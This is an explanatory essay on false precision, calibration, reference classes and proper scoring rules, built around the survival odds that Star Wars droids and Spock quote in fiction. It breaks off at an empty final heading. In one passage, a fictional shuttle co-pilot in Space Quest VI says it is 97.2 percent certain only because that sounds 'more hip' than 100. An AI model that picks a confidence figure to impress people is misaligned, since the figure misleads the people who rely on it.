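# False precision and calibration: the odds quoted by fictional machines and the percentages given by language models

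## The scenes and the terms needed to judge them

False precision means stating a number more finely than the evidence can support. Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated when the events he gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Statisticians and weather forecasters use both ideas routinely, but many people first met the problem in science fiction, where robots, computers and rational aliens quote the odds of survival to several digits, and the heroes usually then survive. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now produce similar figures, often writing a percentage when a user asks how sure they are of an answer. Whether such a figure deserves any trust depends on much the same things in both settings. The fictional cases are easier to start with because anyone can see the whole of them.

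### Two famous sets of odds

In *The Empire Strikes Back* (Kasdan and Brackett, 1980), a Star Destroyer and four TIE fighters are chasing the smuggler Han Solo, whose freighter, the Millennium Falcon, has a broken hyperdrive. He steers into an asteroid field because he thinks only crazy pilots would follow. The droid C-3PO objects, and puts "the possibility of successfully navigating an asteroid field" at "approximately" 3,720 to 1. Solo answers, "Never tell me the odds!"

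The Falcon survives, though Solo never crosses the field. He soon agrees with Princess Leia that the rocks will pulverize them if they stay out much longer, and he hides the ship in a cave on one of the larger asteroids. By then, one of the four fighters chasing him has exploded against a rock, another has scraped a rock and tumbled away, and a giant asteroid has destroyed the last two. Only one of the five ships survives, although people remember the scene as proving the odds wrong. Will Kurt, writing in *Significance*, takes the losses as fairly strong evidence that C-3PO's figure is not far off. They are good evidence that the field is deadly but very weak evidence for 3,720 in particular, since four losses in five attempts would be unremarkable even if one pilot in ten normally got through.

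Spock's odds are older and more precise. In the *Star Trek* episode "Errand of Mercy", which first aired on 23 March 1967, Captain Kirk and Spock, his Vulcan science officer, are stuck on the planet Organia under Klingon occupation and are about to storm the Klingon commander's headquarters. Kirk asks for the odds on their getting out. Memory Alpha's *Errand of Mercy*, an entry in a fan encyclopedia, quotes the reply as "Difficult to be precise, Captain. I should say approximately 7,824.7 to one." Doux Reviews' *Star Trek* (2010) quotes more of the exchange. Kirk repeats the figure as 7,824 to one, Spock adds the missing .7, Kirk remarks that this is a pretty close approximation, and Spock says, "I endeavor to be accurate." After saying that it was difficult to be precise, Spock has given the odds to one decimal place and described that precision as accuracy.

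Kirk and Spock reach the commander's office and take him prisoner, but his guards burst in. At that moment, as DeCandido recounts in *Errand of Mercy* (2015), the Organians, who are really beings of pure energy, make every weapon on both sides too hot to touch. Back on the ship, Spock says that he and Kirk beat the odds. Kirk disagrees: "we didn't have a chance. The Organians raided the game." He has a point, since a rescue that nobody could have foreseen is little evidence of how the fight would have gone. But Kirk had asked about getting out by any means, and a complete estimate would have left some room for unexpected help. One escape can't show whether Spock's estimate was right, so a tally of his many predictions is more useful.

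The critic at Doux Reviews doubts that Spock was serious. She sees no mathematical basis for the figure and takes the exchange as banter between friends who expect to die. That seems a fair reading, and it would excuse Spock, but it would not justify the figure.

### Machines that hedge, or decline

C-3PO does qualify one of the estimates he quotes. Earlier in the same film, when Luke Skywalker is missing overnight on an ice planet, C-3PO passes on R2-D2's estimate, which the script by Kasdan and Brackett gives as a 775 to one chance of survival. He then adds that R2-D2 "has been known to make mistakes... from time to time." He is being kind to the people waiting at the door, but he is also commenting on the forecaster's record, which a listener needs to know to judge the estimate.

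K-2SO, the security droid in *Rogue One* (2016), sometimes describes a probability without giving a figure. In a clip that Lachenal describes in *K-2SO's Got a Thing for Probability and Odds Just Like C-3PO*, he notices that the heroine, Jyn Erso, is carrying a blaster and asks his captain whether he would like to know the probability of her using it against him. "It's high," the droid says. According to the official site's *Poll* of his best lines, he then adds, "It's very high." In the film's trailer, however, he gives "a 97.6 percent chance of failure", and Logan, in *The Droid in the 'Rogue One' Trailer Is a Liar*, complained that the droid never told the team where he got the data.

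In *Alien* (1979), the ship's computer, Mother, gives no odds. When the captain, Dallas, consults it, it replies that the available data are insufficient, and when he asks "WHAT ARE MY CHANCES?" it answers "DOES NOT COMPUTE," according to Shmoop's *Alien Technology and Modernization Quotes*. Later, when the crew is about to disconnect the android Ash, he makes their chances clear without giving a number: "I can't lie to you about your chances, but... you have my sympathies" (IMDb).

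### From odds to probabilities

Odds of *a* to 1 against an event mean *a* expected failures for each success, so the probability of success is 1/(*a* + 1). C-3PO's odds of 3,720 to 1 therefore imply one success in 3,721 tries. The table below converts the stated figures, assuming each speaker meant odds against.

| Speaker | Figure as stated | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| K-2SO (trailer) | 97.6% chance of failure | 2.4%, or about 41 to 1 against |
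| R2-D2 (script) | 775 to 1 | 1/776, about 0.13% |
| C-3PO | 3,720 to 1 | 1/3,721, about 0.027% |
| Spock | 7,824.7 to 1 | 1/7,825.7, about 0.013% |

Converting the odds to probabilities makes the size of the claims easier to grasp. Spock's estimate is roughly half of C-3PO's, and both are so small that most people would take them to mean "no chance". Spock's correction of Kirk, from 7,824 to 7,824.7, lowers the probability by only about 1 in 87 million.

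C-3PO's sentence needs that assumption about "against" more than the others do, because its wording is muddled. People quote odds for or against an outcome, but he attaches them to a "possibility" without saying which he means. Tropedia's *Never Tell Me the Odds*, a catalogue of such scenes, points out that the literal reading would give the Falcon 3,720 chances of success to one of failure, or 99.97%. The falling rocks and the droid's panic rule that reading out. Fans tend to correct the line when they quote it from memory. A feature on the official site, *From a Certain Point of View*, quotes it as "The odds of successfully navigating an asteroid field are 3,720 to 1!" This version replaces "possibility" with the correct word, "odds", but still omits "against" and also drops "approximately", his only hedge.

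The statistician Sharon Lohr, in *Star Wars Characters Who Should Have Been Statisticians*, suggests better versions of C-3PO's line. If he insists on odds, he should say that the odds against successfully navigating an asteroid field are 3,720 to 1. He could instead estimate the probability of success at 1/3,721, or report that only about 3 in every 10,000 previous crews who tried it have survived. (Lohr's text transposes two digits and prints 3,270 and 1/3,271, which also rounds to 3 in 10,000.) The survival count is the clearest version because it includes what was counted as well as the result, but C-3PO could honestly give it only if he had records of those crews.

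### Precision, accuracy and calibration

Precision is how finely a number is stated, whether or not the number is correct. A traveller who says the train leaves at 17:42 is more precise than one who says "about a quarter to six", even if it actually leaves at 17:30.

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. A clock that shows the seconds but runs ten minutes fast is precise but inaccurate, while a neighbour who glances at the sun and says "around noon" may well be closer to the correct time.

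False precision means giving a figure more digits than the evidence supports. If someone judges by eye that a room is about five metres long and writes down 16.404 feet, the conversion is correct but the three decimals are worthless, because the guess could easily be half a metre out. Scholars Online's *Mr. Spock, Pseudo-scientist* criticises Spock for this and includes a fan joke that it takes 1.000000 Vulcans to change a light bulb. The essay goes a little too far in calling 7,824.7 to one less accurate than "about 8000 to one", because nobody knows the true odds and so nobody can tell which figure is closer. The decimal leads the listener to think that Spock knows more than he can. A purer case comes from the computer game *Space Quest VI*, which Tropedia also lists. A shuttle's automatic co-pilot says he is "97.2 percent certain" of reaching a planet. When the hero asks why only 97.2,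 the co-pilot explains that he thought it would sound "more hip" to the audience than 100.

Accuracy works well for clocks and rooms, where there is a true value to compare with. A probability for a single event is harder to check, because the event either happens or doesn't. Scholars Online concludes that for a determinate event "there are no odds", since odds are a measure of ignorance. Even so, we can ask whether someone measures his own ignorance well, though answering that takes many forecasts. Lohr's example is a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 40% of the days to which he gives a 40% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage. Galef's *The Scout Mindset*, a book on judgement, applies the idea to trivia. Readers answer up to forty questions, mark how sure they are of each answer, and check each level of confidence separately. Someone who gets 6 right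 out of the 10 answers he was "55% sure" of has scored 60% at that level, which is close. Galef considers perfect calibration an ideal that nobody reaches.

Lohr applies this test and finds that C-3PO "may be one of the worst calibrated forecasters in the galaxy". She writes that nothing he rates as highly probable happens in the first six films, and her examples are destruction in the asteroid field, death in an attack on a Star Destroyer and Luke's death on the ice planet. The verdict is probably fair as a joke but statistically weak, because there are only three cases, the last estimate was R2-D2's, and the writers needed their heroes alive for the next scene. A proper test of one chance in 3,721 would also take many thousands of flights, more than any film could show.

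A precise probability can be well or badly calibrated, and so can a coarse one. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, so a given number comes up with probability 1/37, or 2.7027%. Those decimals are justified because they follow from the construction of a fair wheel, and over a few million spins the frequency would settle near them. A weather app that shows an 83.7% chance of rain on days when it rains half the time is precise but badly calibrated, and rounding the number would not fix that. A friend who says he is "90% sure" to arrive by eight, and manages it one evening in three, uses a coarse number and is just as badly calibrated. A forecaster who uses only multiples of ten may be very well calibrated, if it rains on seven in ten of her 70% days. The number of digits therefore doesn't show whether a forecast is good. K-2SO's "very high" avoids false digits, but no one can check it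 until someone decides what range of percentages the phrase covers.

### What to ask of a quoted probability

Solo ignores whatever C-3PO does know when he refuses to hear the odds. A listener with more time could ask which cases the number comes from. Lohr asks whether the droid had a galactic database of one successful crossing and 3,720 failures or ran a simulation, and whether he allowed for the pilot's skill and the type of field. For contrast, she cites US National Weather Service figures showing that lightning killed an average of 27 people a year in the United States from 2009 to 2018 and injured 243. Dividing those 270 people by a population of about 330 million gives a yearly risk of roughly one in 1,222,000. That chance is smaller than any in the films, and the estimate is far easier to trust because anyone can redo the calculation and dispute its inputs.

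The forecaster's record also matters, and it matters more when he cannot show how he reached his estimate. C-3PO gives some of R2-D2's record when he mentions that R2-D2 makes mistakes "from time to time", but he doesn't say how often or on what sort of question.

The margin of error also determines how many digits of an estimate are meaningful. An essay from Scholars Online imagines a more candid Spock, who tells his captain that he can compute an answer of 28.63725, but that it isn't worth relying on because its margin of error is in the thousands. With a margin that wide, even the first digit is meaningless. For the night outside the Klingon headquarters, the essay suggests that Spock answer "Exceedingly poor" instead of giving a number.

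## Finding the reference class behind a number

Even if C-3PO had records of earlier flights through asteroid fields, he would have had to choose which of them to count. The set of past cases used to estimate a probability is called the reference class, and the frequency of the outcome within that set is the base rate. Every flight belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates usually differ, so a forecaster with perfect records could honestly quote several different odds for the same flight. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

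### One event, many classes

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, cite John Venn (1866) and Hans Reichenbach among the early sources on the problem and illustrate it with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people in the crowd, only 10 paid to get in. The crowd includes 10 Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only person there who is both a Scout and a Canadian. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians, and all three frequencies are correct.

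The counts in this version show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people, but only ten people paid in total. One of them must therefore be both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. Real records rarely overlap in a way that allows this kind of deduction.

Narrowing the class until everyone in it resembles the person in question soon fails, as Roth and Tolbert explain. An insurer who wants to estimate the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year can look at past customers of her age, sex, weight and medical history, but if he insists on people who match her in every respect, he has nobody left to count. Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but two narrow classes can still conflict. Suppose that nine in ten English people who move to Madeira are harmed by it, while nine in ten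 consumptives who move there benefit. A doctor with a consumptive English patient would probably rely on the figure for consumptives, and he may well be right, but his reason comes from medicine and appears in neither set of statistics. Without such a reason, Reichenbach thought, the only course was to collect data on people who belong to both classes.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects frequency accounts of probability and also the other main accounts, at least those that give any guidance on what to believe. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which facts about a case should shape the belief. Hájek's answer is to treat every probability as conditional on something. The chance that a ship survives given that it is a freighter and the chance that it survives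 given that Han Solo is flying it are then different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. He concedes that this leaves open which of them to act on.

### Which flights C-3PO could have counted

C-3PO gives the odds of successfully navigating "an asteroid field", which suggests the broadest reference class, covering any ship, any pilot and any field. This class would contain the most records, but it would combine survey ships moving slowly with fugitives flying at full speed.

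C-3PO could have counted only ships under pursuit, whose base rate of success is probably lower because their pilots have less time to choose a path. Or he could have counted only skilled pilots, who presumably do better. Lohr asks whether C-3PO knows that Obi-Wan Kenobi and Jango Fett both got through asteroid fields in an earlier episode. Those two successes don't establish a base rate for skilled pilots, because people don't tell stories about the ones who crashed.

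Solo's own flights seem the most relevant class, but they are also the least informative. The films show no earlier crossing by him, and his record of surviving other dangers is perfect, as it is for every living pilot. The count also depends on what "successfully" means. Solo saves the ship by hiding on an asteroid, which a database of completed crossings might not list as a success.

Narrowing the reference class improves an estimate when the data are good. The one-in-1,222,000 yearly chance of a lightning strike is an average over the whole American population. Lohr also cites figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showing that, from 2006 to 2021, 80% of the people killed by lightning were male and 73% of the deaths came in June, July and August. A man's risk of being killed by lightning is therefore about four times a woman's, and anyone's risk in January is far below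 the average. These refinements are possible because the records cover hundreds of deaths and include each victim's sex and date of death.

Roth and Tolbert argue that making many predictions also eases the problem. Suppose two models of survival in asteroid fields both fit the records for every class that anyone has checked, but one gives pilots like Solo a 20% chance and the other gives them 0.03%. If there are thousands of such pilots, they form a new class, and counting the survivors will show that at least one of the models is wrong, which Solo's single flight cannot do.

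### Asteroid belts in the solar system

Real asteroid belts are a very different reference class. In SpaceRef's *NASA New Horizon's Mission* (2006), Alan Stern, who led the New Horizons mission to Pluto, put the chance of the probe hitting an asteroid in the main belt at "far less than one in one billion". C-3PO's odds imply a 99.97% chance of destruction, so the real risk is around a billion times smaller. Stern's team expected from statistics alone that the probe might by chance pass 1 to 3 million kilometres from a small asteroid. The team found one, 3 to 5 kilometres across, that the probe would pass at about 104,000 kilometres, roughly a quarter of the distance to the Moon.

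The asteroid belt contains many rocks, but it is so large that they are far apart. In *The Density of the Asteroid Belt*, written for NASA's Lucy mission, Knudsen (2025) estimates that 0.7 to 1.9 million asteroids are at least a kilometre wide, and that all the belt's asteroids together have 3 to 4% of the Moon's mass. She gives the average distance between the larger ones as a few hundred thousand kilometres, but her figures for their number and the belt's volume imply a distance closer to three million kilometres. That agrees better with the "several million kilometers" that David Morrison of NASA's Ames Research Center gave in Scientific American's *In science fiction movies, the "asteroid belt" is always pictured* (1997). With either spacing, Lucy will never need to fire its thrusters to avoid an asteroid.

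Stern's figure can't have come from counting past crossings. Knudsen puts the number of missions that have flown into or past the belt at about 15. Even if all of them came through unharmed, that would be weak evidence of a low risk, since fifteen trips with a one in ten risk each would still all be safe about one time in five. The billion has to come from a physical calculation that uses the number of rocks, their sizes and the space between them. Before Pioneer 10 first crossed the belt in the early 1970s, there were no crossings to count. NASA recalls that the danger was an open question for the mission, and the astronomer Tom Gehrels says that some scientists were seriously worried. So a precise probability doesn't always need a record of similar events, provided that someone can measure what causes them.

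None of this shows that C-3PO was wrong. The Falcon is surrounded by rocks, and a pilot who relied on Stern's figure there would die within minutes. The two places have little in common besides the name, which is a good reason to check what a class contains before using its base rate.

### Will Kurt's calculation

In an article in Significance, Will Kurt tries to combine C-3PO's records with what the audience knows about Solo. He accepts the odds for pilots in general but objects that C-3PO's data cover all pilots, while Solo is far from average, or, in his word, a "badass". He uses Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a prior belief and revises it as data arrive.

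He uses the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is, from 0 to 100%. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β, which act as counts of successes and failures. The average of the curve is α/(α + β), and the curve narrows as the counts grow.

Kurt first invents a database for C-3PO, with 2 pilots who survived an asteroid field and 7,440 who died. The average is 2/7,442, or 1/3,721, which matches the droid's odds exactly (though two survivors leave the true rate quite uncertain). He then puts a number on the audience's faith in Solo. Solo has survived everything so far, and Kurt feels more strongly that he will make it than C-3PO does that he won't, so he settles on 20,000 to 1 in Solo's favour. As a Beta distribution, that is 20,000 successes and 1 failure. Finally he adds the two sets of counts:

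- successes: 20,000 + 2 = 20,002
- failures: 1 + 7,440 = 7,441
- average chance of survival: 20,002/27,443, or about 73%

Kurt rounds this to "roughly 75%" and reads it as a measure of suspense. The audience still expects Solo to live but is now nervous.

The example is an engaging way to introduce prior beliefs, and its arithmetic is right, but adding the counts is a problem. Adding is correct when all the trials share one unknown success rate, as repeated tosses of one bent coin do. Here it treats the 7,442 recorded flights as if Solo had made them all himself and died on 7,440 of them. But Kurt's complaint about C-3PO was that other pilots' flights are a poor guide to Solo's. If he's right, another pilot's flight shouldn't count as much as one of Solo's own.

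The result also depends heavily on numbers that nobody in the film mentions. C-3PO would have quoted the same odds from a database of 20 survivors and 74,400 deaths, but Kurt's calculation would then give Solo a 21% chance. Similarly, the prior odds of 20,000 to 1 could also come from 20 successes and a thousandth of a failure, which is the same average belief held much less firmly. With the original database, that prior gives Solo about a 0.3% chance. So the 73% reflects the sizes Kurt chose for two imaginary records at least as much as anything about asteroids or Solo.

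Kurt bases his prior on what everyone knows about how adventure films treat their heroes. He asks the reader to imagine watching the film for the first time and hearing a friend announce, at this point, that Han is dead, which would sound absurd. That is a good reference class for someone in the audience, but C-3PO can't use it. It also fits badly with the rest of the calculation. If the screenwriters are protecting Han, the deaths of 7,440 strangers are no evidence about him, and the audience should stay at 20,000 to 1. If his skill is protecting him, the deaths are relevant, but a few narrow escapes come nowhere near justifying 20,000 to 1.

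### Letting pilots differ

A statistician who wanted to use both the general record and Solo's own would normally give each pilot a separate survival rate. In outline, the model has an average rate across all pilots, *m*, and a number *k* that describes how alike they are. When *k* is large, nearly every pilot has a rate close to the average. When *k* is small, most pilots are hopeless and a few are superb. If Solo has made *n* comparable flights and survived *s* of them, his expected chance on the next one is

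(*k* × *m* + *s*) / (*k* + *n*).

Other pilots' flights now enter only through *m* and *k*. With *m* at 1/3,721, and Solo surviving every comparable flight so far, the formula gives these results:

| How alike pilots are | No earlier flights | 1 survived | 3 survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 (wildly different) | 0.027% | 50% | 75% |
| *k* = 10 | 0.027% | 9% | 23% |
| *k* = 100 | 0.027% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
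| *k* = 1,000 (much the same) | 0.027% | 0.13% | 0.33% |

The values of *k* are only illustrations, and a full analysis would allow for uncertainty in *m* as well. But the model gives more sensible results than Kurt's sum. A pilot with no record starts at the base rate, and each comparable flight he survives raises his estimated chance of survival, by more when pilots differ more. Making C-3PO's database ten times larger, with the same proportion of survivors, changes nothing in the table. One cell happens to match Kurt's rounded 75%, but it assumes that pilots differ greatly and that this one has survived three earlier crossings.

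C-3PO's records would barely help him choose a row. A pilot who dies on his first crossing never makes a second, so nobody can tell whether he was a poor pilot or an ordinary one in a deadly place. To estimate *k*, C-3PO would need data on pilots who do something dangerous many times and usually live.

### Base rate first, then the details

Most forecasters don't have a model like this, but they can work in the same order. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Kahneman describes learning to do this from a bad forecast of his own. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the textbook would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox's own estimate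 had been as hopeful as the rest, but he now realised that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated their own team slightly below average. The team took eight more years to finish the book, which was never used.

Kahneman calls the team's first approach the inside view because it started from their own plan and progress. Fox's second answer took the outside view, which starts from a class of similar cases. Kahneman and Lovallo argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's outside-view forecast a fluke and doesn't offer it as proof. He argues more generally that a well-chosen class puts a forecast in the right range, and that the forecaster should then adjust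 it for whatever is special about the case.

Philip Tetlock, who ran a large forecasting tournament team called the Good Judgment Project, found that his best forecasters worked in the same order. Econlib (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, his book with Dan Gardner. Asked whether the Renzetti family owns a pet, these forecasters would first look up what share of American households own one, about 62%, and only then consider the details about the family. Actuarial Review notes that actuaries work the same way.

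The base rate can be very rough and still be useful. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) takes the chance of a war between North and South Korea in the next ten years that kills more than 1,000 people. A poor forecaster might think of North Korea as crazy and say 90%. A better one notices that the two countries haven't fought for about 50 years, so the chance per decade shouldn't be much above 20%, and adjusts from there. (The armistice was in 1953, so by 2016 the gap was over 60 years and the starting figure should be a little lower.)

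There is some evidence that the full set of practices works. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Tetlock's project beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and by 78% in its second. The project also ran a randomised trial of a one-hour training module that taught the outside view, along with probabilistic reasoning and common biases. Because the module combined these topics, the trial's overall result can't show how much of any benefit came from starting with the base rate.

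To apply the method to the Falcon, we would start with C-3PO's 3,720 to 1 and estimate how much better Solo's chances are than other pilots'. Suppose that pilots of his ability are 20 times as common among the survivors as among the dead. The odds against him then shorten by a factor of 20, to 186 to 1, and his chance rises to about 0.5%. To reach Kurt's 73%, the factor would have to be about 10,000. Anyone who believes the 73% is therefore claiming that no more than one dead pilot in 10,000 was as good as Solo, which means there was probably none among Kurt's 7,440 dead.

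### An officer who shows his work

In a parody that has circulated online, a starship is about to fly through a nebula containing a spatial anomaly. An officer in Spock's role, better prepared than the original, puts the odds against survival at 3,745 to 1. The captain starts to dismiss the figure, then stops and demands to know where it came from.

The officer explains that about two million ships have flown into such conditions in the past fifty years, and 542 came out intact. Those counts alone give odds of roughly 3,690 to 1. He then weighted each case by how recent it was and how closely the ship resembled theirs. For example, he counted one survivor as 24% of a case because it was from 47 years ago and the ship was about five times as large. When the captain asks about determination and the human spirit, the officer says he included those too. Over three years, this crew has succeeded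 24.5% more often than expected from the statistics, and 29.2% more often when he quoted the odds to three or more significant digits.

The last figure is the best joke in the piece, and the method behind it is sound. Kurt had to base his confidence in Solo on the audience's knowledge of films, but the officer uses evidence from within the story. He has noticed that heroes beat precise odds, kept a tally, and found that this raises their chances by about a quarter. That increase makes very little difference to a chance this small.

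His working also lets the captain dispute specific steps, such as whether 24% is too much weight for such an old ship or whether three years is too short a record for the crew. The final digits remain doubtful, because 542 survivors leave a margin of error of several per cent even before the weighting, and "about 3,700 to 1" would have been enough. But the number is based on two million cases, so it should be taken more seriously than the same number given without any data. The captain decides to go around.

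## How to score a record of predictions

The officer in the nebula parody kept a record of how his crew did against the odds. The simplest way to score such a record is to count correct calls. But then a forecaster who gave rain a 55% chance and one who gave it 99% are equally right if it rains and equally wrong if it doesn't, so the score doesn't reflect how confident each of them was.

Meteorologists had argued about better scoring rules for more than half a century when Brier (1950) proposed one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters who knew the scoring system would start "playing the system". It is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything except what they believed.

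### The Brier score

The Brier score codes the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, squares it, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.3², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.7², or 0.49, if it stays dry. (Brier also added the squared error for "no rain", which doubles every score, so his own scale runs from 0 to 2.)

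To see why the score rewards honesty, let *p* be the true chance of rain and *q* the chance that the forecaster states. With probability *p* it rains and the penalty is (1 − *q*)². With probability 1 − *p* it stays dry and the penalty is *q*². The expected penalty is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster has no control over the first term, which depends only on the weather. The second term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. If the true chance is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. Small departures from the true chance, including those that come from rounding, add very little to the expected penalty. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

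The difference between the forecast and the outcome has to be squared so that forecasters don't gain by exaggerating. If the Weather Bureau had used the plain difference, a forecaster who believed in a 70% chance of rain would have expected a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. He would have done best to forecast 100% whenever he thought rain more likely than not.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory, including how to use such rules to fit and train models. The report became a standard journal article in 2007. It classes counting correct calls as proper but not strictly proper, because an exaggerated forecast often gets the same expected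 score as an honest one but never a better one.

A proper score can still fail to encourage honest forecasts if the forecaster's reward depends on it in the wrong way. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes how a prize for the winner distorts forecasts in the football prediction tournaments run by the mathematics department at the University of York. With a few matches left, a player in third place who believes that a team has a 55% chance of winning has good reason to say 100% in the hope of overtaking the leaders. When MacKay was leading in 2010, he made his last forecasts more cautious than his calculations. He concludes that players must submit all their forecasts in advance, and that a weather forecaster's bonus should be proportional to the score instead of depending on a threshold.

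### The logarithmic score

The main alternative, the logarithmic score, dates from a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society. In *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), Good suggested it as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory. The score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. As a penalty, or log loss, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. When an event happens, the penalty is 0.69 if the forecaster gave it 50%, 4.61 if he gave it 1%, and infinite if he called it impossible. This rule is strictly proper too. The expected penalty is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), and setting its derivative to zero gives *q* = *p*.

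The Brier score and log loss differ most over long odds like C-3PO's. Suppose the true chance of getting through an asteroid field were 1 in 100 and C-3PO said 1 in 3,721. His expected Brier score would be only about 1% worse than that of a forecaster who said 1 in 100, because the two probabilities are less than one percentage point apart. His expected log loss would be nearly 50% worse. Log loss is therefore the better rule for testing whether a forecaster can tell a slim chance from a negligible one.

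A score can also include a penalty for false alarms, which C-3PO never faces when he announces disaster. MacKay gives a rule for an earthquake forecaster in a place where the chance is normally below one in a million. She receives a fixed payment minus the probability she states, and if an earthquake comes, she also loses the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Raising her forecast to one in ten costs her a tenth of her pay if nothing happens. If the earthquake comes, the additional loss is 2.3 units for a forecast of one in ten and 13.8 for one in a million.

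### Scoring C-3PO's forecast

The table scores C-3PO's forecast in the asteroid field alongside two others, assuming that Solo's escape counts as a successful crossing.

| Stated chance of survival | Brier, ship survives | Log loss, ship survives | Brier, ship destroyed | Log loss, ship destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-3PO, 1 in 3,721 | 0.9995 | 8.22 | 0.00000007 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
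| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

C-3PO's forecast gets nearly the worst possible Brier score. It would have scored almost perfectly if a rock had hit the ship, even though the quality of the forecast would have been the same.

One result is still some evidence. The Falcon's survival was about 1,860 times as probable under a 50% forecast as under C-3PO's, so it should move a listener who is choosing between the two a long way towards 50%. The gap between the two log losses, 7.53, is the natural logarithm of 1,860. But a listener who had excellent reasons to trust C-3PO's database, and started out 10,000 to 1 in favour of the droid's figure, would still favour it by about 5 to 1 after the escape.

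But on a single event, an overconfident forecaster scores well if he happens to be right. A passenger who was certain that the Falcon would make it gets a perfect score on both rules, even if he says the same before every flight. One event can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

It takes many predictions to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. MacKay compares a forecaster whose probabilities are all ten percentage points out with someone who knows the true chances, which are about even. The worse forecaster still has about a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions, and about 2% after 400. In a 2010 World Cup prediction tournament, MacKay beat the runner-up, who was copying bookmakers' odds, by an average of 0.002 over 64 matches. By his own rule of thumb, a convincing margin would have been 0.02, and he says he probably got lucky.

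### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score of 0.2 could come from a well-calibrated forecaster facing unpredictable events or a careless one facing easy events. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score so that the two look different. The method puts forecasts with the same stated probability into a group and compares each group's stated probability with how often its events happened. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the result as

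Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Despite the name, a large value means poor calibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, *f*, so it is high when the forecaster's numbers separate likely events from unlikely ones. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), so it depends only on the events.

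Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts at 90%, of which seven come true, and ten at 20%, of which two come true. Nine of the twenty events happen, an overall frequency of 45%.

- Reliability: half of (0.9 − 0.7)² plus half of (0.2 − 0.2)², which is 0.02.
- Resolution: half of (0.7 − 0.45)² plus half of (0.2 − 0.45)², which is 0.0625.
- Uncertainty: 0.45 × 0.55, which is 0.2475.

The Brier score is 0.02 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.205, and averaging the twenty squared errors directly gives the same answer.

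Siegert shows that these terms are also differences between Brier scores, which makes them easier to interpret. If the forecaster had said 70% each time he said 90%, his score would have been 0.185, so his overconfidence added 0.02 to his score. If he had said 45% every time, he would have scored 0.2475. His resolution is the difference between that score and 0.185.

A forecaster who always says 45% is perfectly calibrated on these events, because 45% of them happened. But her forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the twenty to prepare for, and her score of 0.2475 is worse than the overconfident forecaster's 0.205. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about forecasts that just repeat the local climate, which are calibrated by construction but often not sharp, meaning that their probabilities are rarely close to 0% or 100%. So even if Lohr is right that C-3PO is badly calibrated,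 the droid's numbers may still be useful.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert, in material on checking weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can fix calibration after the fact but can't improve resolution. A listener can learn to treat one forecaster's "90%" as 70%, but no similar adjustment will extract more information from a forecaster who says 45% every day.

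Brier gave a real example of this from a series of 85 rain forecasts. It rained about 7% of the time when the forecaster gave it less than a 20% chance, and about half the time when he gave it 80% or more. Rain was more common when he gave it a high chance, but his high percentages were much too high, and Brier advised him to adjust his scale. Small groups of predictions can mislead, because a forecaster whose 90% predictions are right exactly 90% of the time in the long run will still get seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time.

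The uncertainty term also makes it hard to compare people who forecast different things. Someone who says 10% every day in a place where it rains on one day in ten scores 0.09, while someone who says 50% every day where it rains on half of all days scores 0.25, though neither has any skill at telling rainy days from dry ones. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events, so ranking C-3PO, Spock and a television weatherman by their scores would mean very little.

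### Spock's record

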